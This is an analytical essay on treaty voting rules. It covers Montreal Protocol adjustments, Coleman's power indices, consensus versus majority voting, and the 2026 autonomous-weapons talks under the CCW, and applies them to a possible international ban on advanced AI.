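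In 1990 the parties replaced this test with a double majority. Under the London Amendment, published in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the two thirds must include a majority of the "Article 5" parties present and voting and a majority of the others. Article 5 parties are developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person a year, and they get extra time to comply. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, observes that the new test made it easier to act without the consent of some important actors. The United States, for instance, could no longer count its large share of world consumption and had only one vote in its group.

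Today 148 states are Article 5 parties and 49 are not. The EU can cast its members' votes but has no additional vote, so there are 197 votes in all. If every state votes, an adjustment needs 132 votes, including at least 75 from Article 5 parties and at least 25 from the other states.

The smallest blocking coalition is therefore 25 states from the developed group, with under 13% of the votes. They could stop a proposal that the other 172 states supported. The EU's 27 members all belong to this group, so they can block any adjustment by themselves. The other 22, including the United States, Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom, are too few to deny a proposal a majority in the group.

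Preventing a majority in the Article 5 group takes 74 no votes, but 66 are enough to prevent the overall two thirds. At full turnout, the separate majority for developing countries therefore never changes the result. It presumably mattered more in 1990, before China and India had joined. Both conditions count only parties present and voting, so these numbers also depend on turnout. If only 30 of the 49 developed parties voted, 15 of them could block an adjustment.

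The new voting rule was part of an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) lists just 65 ratifications by July 1993. The old rule still applied to everyone else, so the handbook prints the old condition in brackets beside the new one. A vote in those years would have started an argument about which test to use, unless the proposal passed both. A drafter who expects to revise a voting rule should state which version governs while only some parties have accepted the change.

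### Adjustments and amendments

The parties cannot use an adjustment to add a substance to the Protocol or remove one. For that they need an amendment.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Limits and dates for listed substances, and the values that measure their effect on ozone or climate | Any part of the Protocol, including the list of substances |
| Vote if consensus fails | Two thirds, with a majority in each group | Two thirds |
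| Who is bound | Every party | Parties that ratify |
| Entry into force | Normally six months after notice | After enough ratifications, usually 20 |

An amendment is thus slightly easier to adopt by vote than an adjustment, but it takes much longer to bind every party. The parties adopted both at their Copenhagen meeting in November 1992. The adjustments, which brought forward the phase-out of CFCs, bound all parties from 22 September 1993. The amendment added substances including the pesticide methyl bromide and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as a less harmful replacement for CFCs. It entered into force in June 1994, but China and India did not ratify it until 2003, and Russia did not until December 2005, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1992).

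The best-known amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the earlier chemicals in cooling equipment. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed to phase them down on 15 October 2016 in Kigali, after seven years of negotiations. The amendment entered into force in 2019, and 175 of the 198 parties have ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The other 23 have no obligation to reduce HFCs. They face some pressure to join, because from 2033 states bound by the amendment may not trade HFCs with those outside it.

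Ratifying Kigali also extended the majority's power. The text in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) lets parties adjust the global warming values of HFCs, and because HFCs are now a controlled substance, parties can also tighten the limits on them by adjustment. In *10 Years After Kigali* (2026), written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, Kaur, Doniger and colleagues want governments to look for ways to speed up the phase-down. An adjustment could do that without another decade of ratifications. It presumably would not bind the 23 holdouts, since they have no HFC limits to adjust, although Article 2(9) refers to "all Parties". It is less clear whether those 23 could vote on it.

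### Seven rounds of adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven rounds: London in 1990, Copenhagen in 1992, Vienna in 1995, Montreal in 1997, Beijing in 1999, Montreal again in 2007, and Quito in 2018.

The first two adjustments changed the treaty most. In 1987 developed countries had promised only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. DeSombre recounts that the parties turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. The original Protocol required only a freeze on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, but the 1993 handbook shows production and consumption ending at the start of 1994, apart from essential uses and a limited allowance for supplying developing countries. States that had ratified a 50% cut were therefore obliged to stop almost entirely, and the change bound them internationally without needing any parliament's approval.

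Later adjustments dealt mostly with substances that amendments had added. In 1995 the parties agreed to phase out methyl bromide in developed countries by 2010. In 1997 they moved that deadline up to 2005 and set a 2015 deadline for developing countries.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that in 1995 developing countries accepted an HCFC freeze in 2016 and a phase-out by 2040. In 2007 the parties brought these dates forward to 2013 and 2030, with interim cuts and a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040. They raised the cut required of developed countries by 2010 from 65% to 75%. The 2007 decision also promised developing countries "stable and sufficient" funding, so the majority did not simply impose the faster schedule on them.

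None of these rounds went to a vote. Kemp (2014), in *Framework for the Future*, found that the parties to the Protocol had taken all their decisions by consensus. The parties also adopted the Quito adjustments by consensus.

### Whether an unused vote changes the bargaining

Advocates of voting explain this record by saying that delegations compromise sooner when they could lose a vote, an argument also found in the UN's guide to decision-making. Kemp compares the unused vote to a sword of Damocles. *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision Making* (2024), by Trash Hero, a group that campaigns against plastic waste, makes the same argument.

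The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for it is thin. Kemp relies on 13 interviews, his own observation of negotiations, and studies of other institutions, such as the EU's Council, where ministers may vote but seldom do. One would expect unanimous decisions if the threat of a vote worked, but also if the parties wanted roughly the same thing, and nobody can rerun the ozone talks without Article 2(9) to find out which explanation is right. Comparing them with the climate talks, where no such vote exists, does not answer the question either, because replacing the propellant in a spray can is much easier than replacing coal.

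The behaviour of governments that oppose such votes is more persuasive evidence that the option of a vote matters even when nobody uses it. In 1991 Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected to including a last-resort two-thirds vote in the climate convention's rules of procedure, as Grist reports. Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations* explains that the climate secretariat had modelled the proposal on existing treaties, including those on ozone. Opponents have kept it out for more than thirty years, which suggests that they think an unused option makes a difference, though they may instead have feared that somebody would call a vote.

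However, the option of a two-thirds vote does not always produce a compromise. The parties to the Protocol met again in Kigali in November 2026 and adopted 22 decisions. But the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on arrangements for new atmospheric monitoring stations and adopted no decision on them, and that they postponed a proposal on licensing and illegal trade until next year. Their rules of procedure also allow a two-thirds vote on other matters of substance, so the parties could have voted. The HFC negotiations lasted seven years even though two thirds of the parties could have adopted an amendment at any point.

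The HFC case suggests that the threat of a vote depends on whether the result binds the losing states. A state that loses a vote on an amendment can decline to ratify it, so it has little reason to give way beforehand, whereas it has to comply with an adjustment even if it voted against it. An unused right to vote therefore probably affects bargaining over adjustments, though the effect could fade. WTO members also have a right to vote, but it hardly influences anyone because nobody expects them to use it.

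### Whether the parties can loosen a limit

Article 2(9) does not limit adjustments to tightening controls, although that is what they are known for. It allows the parties to decide on "further adjustments and reductions of production or consumption". If every adjustment had to be a reduction, the word "adjustments" would be unnecessary. The best counterargument is that the Protocol's preamble names the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective. A large increase would be hard to reconcile with that objective, or to base on a scientific assessment as the article requires. Still, a preamble guides interpretation and does not normally prohibit what an operative article permits.

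The parties have relaxed a control slightly this way. In 1995 they decided that the small quantity of HCFCs allowed to developed countries in the last years of the phase-out could be used only to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. In Quito in 2018 they allowed other uses, such as servicing old fire-protection systems, without raising the quantity.

The 1999 round is harder to classify. Factories in developed countries had been allowed to produce extra CFCs for developing countries, up to 15% of their 1986 output. The parties replaced that limit with an allowance based on what each country had produced for that purpose from 1995 to 1997. This could have increased the allowance for a country that exported heavily, but the same adjustment reduced the allowance in steps to zero by 2010.

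Most relaxations do not need an adjustment. Since 1992 the phase-out of CFCs has exempted uses that the parties agree are essential, and methyl bromide has a similar exemption for critical uses. DeSombre notes that the parties set up a procedure to evaluate applications for essential uses and refused some applications. They could thus keep a strict general limit while permitting, for example, CFCs in asthma inhalers.

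The 1987 text made it harder to cancel a scheduled cut than to add a new one. CFC use was to be halved automatically unless two thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A new cut needed the support of parties with only half of total consumption. Parties with just over a third of consumption could therefore have preserved the scheduled cut, while blocking a further one would have taken more than half. The parties dropped the separate rule for cancellation when they rewrote the CFC schedule in 1990. The same double majority now applies to both tightening and loosening limits, so the 25 developed states that could block a stricter limit could also block a looser one.

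The consequences for an outvoted state still depend on whether the limit is tightened or loosened. A state that opposed a stricter limit would have to obey it. If the limit were loosened, an outvoted state could keep the old one at home, because Article 2(11) lets any party take stricter measures than the Protocol requires, but it could not protect the ozone layer above it from what other states released.

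The parties would need an amendment to remove a substance from the list, and it would free only those that ratified it. They might get close to the same result with an adjustment, since Article 2(9) sets no maximum for a revised limit. A drafter of adjustable limits, for AI or anything else, who wants different majorities for tightening and loosening has to state them in the text and also stop members from using the easier procedure to get a result meant to require the harder one.

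### Why states accepted it

Governments usually guard their right to refuse new obligations, yet nearly two hundred of them gave up part of it under the Protocol. The limited scope of the adjustments helped. Each state knew when it ratified that a majority could change the figures and dates for the listed chemicals but could not add its fertilizer or coal, so it was consenting in advance to a defined kind of change.

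In 1987 the science was less certain than people now tend to assume. DeSombre describes the Protocol as the first global environmental treaty on a problem that was still theoretical. A fixed schedule would have been too strict if the theory was wrong and too weak if it was right. The assessment panels gave the parties a common account of the evidence and a reason to revisit the schedule, which made it easier for a sceptical government to accept a power to adjust it. The evidence soon became much clearer, which also helped.

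Industry did not resist for long. The United States had already restricted some uses of CFCs, and its manufacturers expected further restrictions. DeSombre explains that they preferred worldwide rules to stricter American ones that their foreign competitors could ignore. Some of the main producers, such as DuPont, were also developing substitutes and stood to sell more of them under a global phase-out, so a faster schedule could benefit the companies it regulated.

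Developing countries had contributed little to the damage to the ozone layer and had more urgent problems. The London Amendment, which required a separate majority of them for a binding vote, also created a Multilateral Fund to pay their agreed extra costs of complying. Under the amendment, their compliance "will depend upon" the funding and the transfer of technology. If these fall short, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it is unable to comply, and the others may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until a meeting of the parties has considered the matter. Developing countries therefore accepted that a majority could bind them, but on terms that limited what they would lose if the rich countries did not pay. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money.

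Trade restrictions also discouraged states from staying outside the protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties and, later, exports to them. The London Amendment extended these bans to any state that had not accepted the controls on a particular substance. An outvoted state that left to avoid one adjustment would have lost much of its legal supply of the chemicals it wanted to keep using.

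In 2000 DeSombre was still unsure whether the large developing countries would eventually refuse to phase out the chemicals. The phase-out has gone better than she feared, since the secretariat now reports that the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. But she also warned against treating the Protocol as a general model, and her reasons are still good. The chemicals were specific, synthetic and replaceable, and the companies that made them could profit from the change. States probably would not have accepted the same voting rule without those advantages, and no adjustment has yet tested whether a state would obey after losing a vote.

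### When domestic law does not follow

The main legal objection is that a government can more easily agree to be bound by future majority votes under a treaty than make the resulting decisions law at home. In many countries the legislature must approve a treaty, and it may object that it approved the original text, not whatever a later meeting decides.

Gallagher cites President Reagan's objection to the Law of the Sea Convention, which allowed three quarters of its parties to change the seabed mining system for everyone. Reagan said in 1982 that provisions of this kind, which bypassed the Senate, were "clearly incompatible with the United States process on treaties". Five years later the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, which goes further in one respect, because no state has to ratify an adjustment. Gallagher found that this did not seem to attract the negotiators' attention.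 The Protocol's narrower subject probably explains some of the difference in reaction.

Congress then dealt with much of the problem in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which define the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments that its parties adopt. The Act also requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American schedule if the parties speed up theirs. Where the Act and the Protocol conflict, the stricter one applies. So the agency brings a tighter limit into American law through an ordinary regulation, but a looser one would not release American companies from limits that Congress had set.

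American courts have been more cautious about decisions without such a basis. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce a decision by the parties limiting exemptions for methyl bromide. The court treated the decision as a political commitment rather than law, partly because it doubted that Congress could delegate lawmaking to an international body. Because the case concerned exemptions, it does not settle how the court would treat an adjustment under Article 2(9). But it suggests that a clause making later decisions "binding on all Parties" may leave a state in breach of the treaty while its companies are acting lawfully. A drafter can reduce that risk by requiring each state to show, before it joins, that its regulators have the power to apply later adjustments.

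## Calculating who can block under each rule

Under the Montreal Protocol's double majority, at least 25 states have to vote together to block an adjustment, while at the WTO one member can block a decision. From these counts, a drafter can see who can stop a decision, but not how often the body would manage to decide anything or how much one member can do to bring a decision about. Simple arithmetic can answer both questions, but it relies on assumptions about governments.

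### Coleman's three measures

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), the sociologist James Coleman separated the power to stop a decision from the power to start one. His method, best known from the version he published in 1971, begins by listing every way a vote could go. If five members each vote yes or no, there are 32 possible groups of yes voters, from nobody to all five. A group wins if the rule lets it pass the proposal. A member has a *swing* in a winning group if the group would lose without that member.

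Write n for the number of members, W for the number of winning groups and S for the number of swings a particular member has. The economist Dennis Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, gives the measures as follows:

- The body's power to act is W ÷ 2ⁿ, the share of all possible groups that win.
- A member's power to prevent action is S ÷ W, the share of winning groups that would lose without that member.
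- A member's power to initiate action is S ÷ (2ⁿ − W), the share of losing groups that would win if that member joined.

If four of the five members must agree, six groups win. These are the full five and the five different groups of four. Each member belongs to four of the groups of four and has a swing in each. It has no swing in the full group, because the other four could pass the proposal without it. Its power to prevent is therefore 4/6. The other 26 groups lose, so its power to initiate is 4/26.

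| Rule for five members | Power to act | Each member's power to prevent | Each member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1/32 (3%) | 1 | 1/31 (3%) |
| Four of five | 6/32 (19%) | 4/6 (67%) | 4/26 (15%) |
| Simple majority | 16/32 (50%) | 6/16 (38%) | 6/16 (38%) |
| Reverse consensus | 31/32 (97%) | 1/31 (3%) | 1 |

In the last row, a yes means wanting the proposal to take effect, which it does unless all five agree to reject it.

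A member's power to stop a measure and its power to bring one into force swap exactly between unanimity and reverse consensus. The same happens under any other rule if the drafter reverses the motion, so that members vote on rejecting the measure instead of imposing it. If four of five members must agree to impose a measure, any two can stop it, but if four of five must agree to reject it, any two can bring it into force. Reversing the motion swaps the numbers of winning and losing groups but doesn't change how many groups each member's vote is decisive in, so the member's two powers swap as well. The WTO's dispute rules and the Iran snapback both reverse the motion in this way.

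The better-known Banzhaf index measures the chance that one member's vote decides the outcome when the others vote at random. It does not reflect the exchange, because it is 1/16 under both unanimity and reverse consensus. Leech shows that the index is a kind of average of Coleman's two powers (their harmonic mean), so it stays the same when their values are swapped. Under a simple majority the two powers are equal, so *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) uses Coleman's measures only for the election of the president, which needs 60%.

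Some of Coleman's examples, which Leech repeats, have the same arithmetic as reverse consensus. Anyone in a building can set off the fire alarm. Any one of several farmers along a stream can pollute it, and the others have almost no power to prevent that, although a joint decision to stop the pollution would probably need a majority. Without a treaty on AI, governments are in much the same position as the farmers, because any government with enough computing power can let its companies build a dangerous system.

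A veto, by contrast, is only a power to prevent. Coleman found that the UN Security Council's rules had left it "nearly immobilized" from the start and that enlarging it made this worse. If every member votes yes or no, 57 of the 2,048 possible groups could pass a resolution in the original Council of 11 (2.8%), compared with 848 of 32,768 in the present Council of 15 (2.6%). Each permanent member has a power to prevent of 100% and a power to initiate of under 3%. In practice, the Council can act somewhat more easily, because a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

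### A treaty with 100 parties

Coleman's method treats every possible group of supporters as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin. With 100 members, the chance of unanimity is then about one in 10³⁰. This figure is of little use to a drafter, because nobody puts a text to a consensus body when half the members oppose it.

A more realistic calculation gives each party a small probability p of objecting, independently of the others. An objection-based decision passes only if none of the 100 parties objects, which has a probability of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. If p is 1%, the chance of passing is about 37%. If p is 5%, so that on average 95 of the 100 parties would not object, the chance is only 0.6%, or about one in 170. Increasing the number of parties to all 193 members of the UN, with p at 1%, lowers the chance from 37% to 14%.

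If p is 1% and each party also has a 5% chance of staying silent, perhaps because its parliament is in recess or its ministry has not decided, a text still passes 37% of the time under objection-based consensus. Under a rule that requires every party's yes, each party has a 94% chance of giving it, so the text passes about 0.2% of the time (0.94¹⁰⁰). Requiring express agreement therefore makes adoption nearly 180 times less likely, even though the silent parties don't oppose the text.

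A proposal needing a two-thirds vote would pass almost every time in these conditions, since 34 parties would have to vote no to defeat it if all 100 voted. It is at risk only when opposition gets close to a third. With all 100 voting, it passes 78% of the time if each party has a 30% chance of voting no, and 9% of the time if that chance is 40%.

A double majority is meant to protect a group whose interests differ from everyone else's. It requires a majority in each of two groups as well as two thirds of all parties. In this example the groups have 75 and 25 parties, roughly the Montreal Protocol's proportions. If every party has the same 30% chance of voting no, the extra condition lowers the chance of passing only from 78% to 77%. If each of the 25 has a 50% chance of voting no and each of the 75 has a 5% chance, a proposal is practically certain to pass under the two-thirds rule alone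 but fails half the time under the double majority.

The table compares these rules. Its percentages assume that each party also has a 5% chance of staying silent, and its blocking groups assume that everyone votes.

| Rule for 100 parties | Chance of passing if p is 1% | Chance of passing if p is 5% | Who can stop a motion to impose a ban | Who can stop a motion to lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
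| Objection-based consensus | 37% | 0.6% | One party that objects to the ban | One party that objects to ending it |
| Every party must say yes | 0.2% | 0.003% | One party that opposes the ban or says nothing | One party that wants to keep the ban or says nothing |
| Two thirds | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 34 opponents of the ban | 34 supporters of the ban |
| Two thirds, with a majority in each group | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 13 opponents, if all are in the small group | 13 supporters, if all are in the small group |
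| Reverse consensus | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Only all 100 together | Only all 100 together |

The percentages are the same for imposing a ban and lifting one, because they depend only on how many parties object. However, the parties blocking the first motion would be opponents of the ban, while those blocking the second would be its supporters.

Reverse consensus cannot sensibly govern both imposing and lifting a ban, because one party could impose it and another could lift it the same day. Voting theorists usually exclude rules under which two opposing groups can both win, a restriction that Leech dismisses as "little more than a bad habit". He is right about fire alarms, which need no opposite procedure. For a ban, the drafter has to choose whether imposing or lifting gets the easier rule. A ban that lapses unless every party agrees to renew it makes lifting easier, because any one party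 can end it.

### When objections are not independent

Governments talk to one another, belong to alliances and copy their neighbours, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose the 100 parties form 20 blocs of five that always act together, and each bloc has a 5% chance of objecting. A decision that any objection can block then faces 20 possible objections instead of 100, and its chance of passing rises from 0.6% to 36%. Blocs make a two-thirds vote less likely to pass when most parties support it but many oppose it. With 30% opposition, the chance falls from 78% to 61%, because seven blocs can supply the 34 noes needed to block it. Treating parties as independent therefore exaggerates the difference between the two rules, though a large difference remains.

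Coleman observed that a coalition can also raise a body's power to act if its internal rules are looser than the body's, or lower it if they are stricter. Suppose three members of the five-member body agree always to vote the same way. If the body needs unanimity and the three settle their position by majority, the power to act rises from 1/32 to 1/8, because a single dissenter among the three can no longer block. If the body needs only a simple majority but the three vote yes only when all of them agree, the power to act falls from 1/2 to 1/8, because any one of the three can now block.

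States have good reasons to form blocs where majorities decide. Leech and Leech (2006) calculated in *Voting power and voting blocs* that, in a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, one disciplined bloc among otherwise independent members gets nearly complete control long before it reaches 51 members. Each member has less say inside the bloc as it grows, so a member's own power rises only up to a point. Gelman shows in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* that blocs can increase their members' power while reducing the average power of all voters. Under consensus, a state can already block a decision alone, so joining a bloc gives it no more power to do so. Joining presumably makes it easier to object, because the state has company.

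Bargaining also changes the odds. The formula applies to a text that nobody has negotiated, but a competent chair finds the likely objectors beforehand and rewrites the text for them. For 193 members deciding independently to let four texts in five through, roughly the General Assembly's record, each would have to object to only about one text in 865. Few governments are that easy to please, so most objections must be resolved before the meeting. But bargaining can also create objections, because a government that expects a concession for its consent has a reason to withhold it.

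### Power behind an equal veto

The formula also uses the same p for every party, although some governments can object much more safely than others. In *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, Richard Steinberg (2002) found that consensus in the GATT and the WTO left all members better off by roughly similar amounts when they bargained within the rules. The results favoured powerful members when they used threats and inducements from outside the rules, which he describes as "invisibly weighting" the process. Members launched trade rounds by bargaining within the rules, but closed them through these outside threats and inducements. Steinberg calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy", because it respects the formal equality of states while letting the strong ones get most of what they want.

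His main example, recounted in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009), is the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO. Most developing countries had refused several of the proposed agreements. In 1991 the United States and the European Community settled on a plan, which they at first called "the power play", to leave the old GATT and sign a new one with the same substance. Each had promised its most favourable tariffs to every member of the old GATT, but under the new one they would promise them only to countries that accepted the whole package of WTO agreements. A country that refused would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

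The two powers changed what a government would be left with if it refused, from the old GATT to no guarantee at all, so nobody had to override an objection. A veto is of little use to a government that cannot accept the result of refusing. A drafter who gives every party a veto should therefore ask which parties could change what happens to the others if they stay outside the treaty.

Pressure of this kind makes states appear to agree more than they do. Suppose that five strong states each have a 5% chance of objecting, and that pressure cuts the chance to 0.1% for each of the other 95. The decision then passes about 70% of the time, compared with 0.6% if all 100 felt free enough to have a 5% chance of objecting. The difference is due to fear. Focus on the Global South's *power politics in the WTO* (2003) likewise complains that most developing countries go along "against their better judgment".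 Focus is a campaign group that opposed the WTO's agenda, but its description fits Steinberg's account.

The weighting can also weaken over time. Steinberg explains that joint positions among developing countries used to break down because a rich country could offer one of them a better deal on a single issue. Since 1995 developing countries have bundled many issues into a common position, so that each has something to lose by defecting, and they have blocked a range of proposals from the United States and Europe. The United States and Europe also signed trade deals that guarantee dozens of countries access to American and European markets whatever happens at the WTO. They can no longer threaten to close their markets to those countries, so they could not repeat the manoeuvre of 1991. Steinberg wrote this in 2009, and India's success in keeping the investment agreement out of the WTO's rulebook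 suggests he was right.

### Testing unanimity in the laboratory

The calculation so far has assumed that p is the same whichever rule the body uses. But *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) found that people block far more often when blocking is the only way to express doubt.

The experiment had 48 sessions at the University of Bonn in 2012, each with 18 participants who played 50 rounds in changing groups of nine. In each round a computer chose a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability. In the main version, 70 of the 100 balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. Each participant privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, and the group then voted on the jar's colour without talking. All nine earned 100 points if the group was right and 10 if it was wrong. Red was the default, so choosing blue was like adopting a proposal.

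Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine voted blue. Under majority rule with a veto, participants could vote blue, vote red or veto. A single veto made the group's choice red, and otherwise the majority decided. A third set of groups used a simple majority without a veto. A fourth set used the veto rule but labelled the buttons "blue", "abstain" and "red", with red as the veto.

In a second version of the game, the blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, while the red jar held 30 red and 70 blue. A single red ball was strong evidence for the red jar. Even if the other eight participants had all seen blue, the red jar was still almost twice as likely as the blue one.

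| Rule | Wrong decisions when each ball was 70% reliable | Wrong decisions when one red ball was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| The same rule, relabelled | 36.3% | 15.7% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

These figures come from the last 25 rounds, after participants had had time to learn.

With ordinary evidence, groups under unanimity made three times as many mistakes as groups under the veto rule, and nearly all the extra mistakes were failures to choose blue when blue was right. Participants who saw a red ball under unanimity could only accept blue or block it, and they blocked 47% of the time. The theoretical prediction was 23%, because a vote changes the result only when the other eight have all chosen blue, which is a reason to doubt the evidence of one's own red ball. Under the veto rule, participants who saw a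 red ball vetoed only 2% of the time and nearly always cast an ordinary vote for red, leaving the decision to the majority.

When a single red ball was decisive, unanimity did about as well as the veto rule (the small gap was not statistically significant). Simple majority did much worse, because the group could outvote the one person who had seen the warning. The best rule for a decision about AI therefore depends on the kind of evidence governments have. One doubtful government should be able to vote no without stopping everyone if governments hold many rough and conflicting expert opinions, but a government needs a veto if it might discover a flaw that a safe system would almost never have.

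With ordinary evidence, the relabelled rule did almost as badly as unanimity, although it gave participants the same three choices as the veto rule. Many pressed "red" because they had seen red, and that counted as a veto. Bouton and colleagues doubt that a change of labels would mislead experienced voters such as members of the Security Council. They are probably right about the Security Council, but in Montreal in 2022 the Congolese delegate thought he had objected and the UN's lawyer thought he had not, so the names of the options in a treaty also deserve some care.

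The experiment leaves out much of diplomacy because its participants all wanted the same thing and could not talk. Governments talk constantly, and Bouton and colleagues cite earlier work in which discussion before a vote greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule. Governments also often want different things. A state may object because a ban would ruin its largest company, rather than because it has evidence about safety.

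A drafter could use the finding without taking away anyone's veto. Under the clause, a proposal would pass if no party formally objected and more than half expressly voted yes, and parties could vote no without objecting. For any given probability p that a party objects, the proposal would have about the same chance of passing as under objection-based consensus, as long as few parties were silent or opposed. But some governments that would otherwise have objected might settle for voting no. If that reduced p from 5% to 1%, the chance of passing among 100 parties would rise from 0.6% to 37%.

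## Applying the rules to imposing an AI ban

No treaty prohibits the development of superintelligence, and international law generally leaves states free to do what no rule forbids. Development therefore continues by default. If imposing a ban required consensus, any state that wanted to continue could block it.

Those states also gain from delay. If a blocked ban returns to the agenda a year later, the companies have had another year to work on the systems it would prohibit, so an objector can get what it wants just by prolonging the debate. In November 2026, governments held a similar negotiation over a narrower class of AI.

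### The conference on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the CCW as a framework convention with five protocols, each covering a category of weapon such as blinding lasers. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

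The CCW's parties adopted their newest protocol in 2003. They decide by consensus and cannot fall back on a vote, even in disputes about procedure (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus there has shifted from "an aspiration to a requirement".

An expert group had been working under a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, noted that this mandate would end within the year. The review conference, due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what would follow the mandate. If the parties agreed on nothing, the group would presumably have no mandate.

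Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule with a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution that called on the CCW to move to negotiations. Nine states abstained and five voted no: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Of the states that voted yes or no, 97% were in favour.

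That figure overstates the support for binding law, because the resolution asked only for "an instrument", which could be voluntary. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up 77% of its membership. If the convention had allowed a last-resort vote, as the Montreal Protocol does, they could probably have adopted Schialer's mandate by midweek.

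Instead, the conference began with a dispute over observers' speaking rights. The week before, Russia had stopped two smaller CCW meetings from adopting their agendas. It wanted observer organisations to speak only at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". Its target was the EU, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia also blocked the review conference's agenda on Monday 16 November.

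Negotiators discussed the mandate behind closed doors anyway, and its wording weakened over the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the successive versions.

| When | Proposed mandate | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | The result would be a treaty |
| Thursday evening | The same, in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | No part of the proposal was agreed |
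| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | New rules would follow only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The result might not be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer mentioned binding elements |
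| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The text no longer mentioned negotiation or prohibitions |

The parties adopted the last version before dawn. Russia reportedly accepted the word "elaborate" but refused "negotiate", though the two may look like synonyms. The expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, and the parties will decide that afterwards. The words "by consensus" also keep the veto in place. A state that dislikes binding rules can block the draft in the expert group or, if it lets the draft through, block its adoption as a protocol.

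### What the objectors wanted

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper of its own that asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and defence interests. Delegates murmured that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Lack of instructions doesn't explain why Russia objected, because a delegate without them can stay silent, which would have let the text through.

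The United States preferred voluntary norms. Before the conference, it had largely favoured leaving controls to individual states, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering in Geneva while American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The United States might still have rejected a treaty if Russia had given way. When one member is certain to object, others that share its view can be helpful without risking an agreement they oppose. Løvold blames both governments for weakening the text.

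It is harder to tell how many other states were relieved. The same Guardian report lists France and Germany among the countries that advocated a non-binding agreement, although both had joined a call for a strict negotiating mandate in October. They may have changed their position during the week, or the report may be wrong. Under a voting rule, each government would have had to choose, and its choice would have been recorded.

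### How people judged the result

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark called the outcome an "empty agreement", blamed the consensus principle, and urged frustrated states to take the issue to another assembly. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

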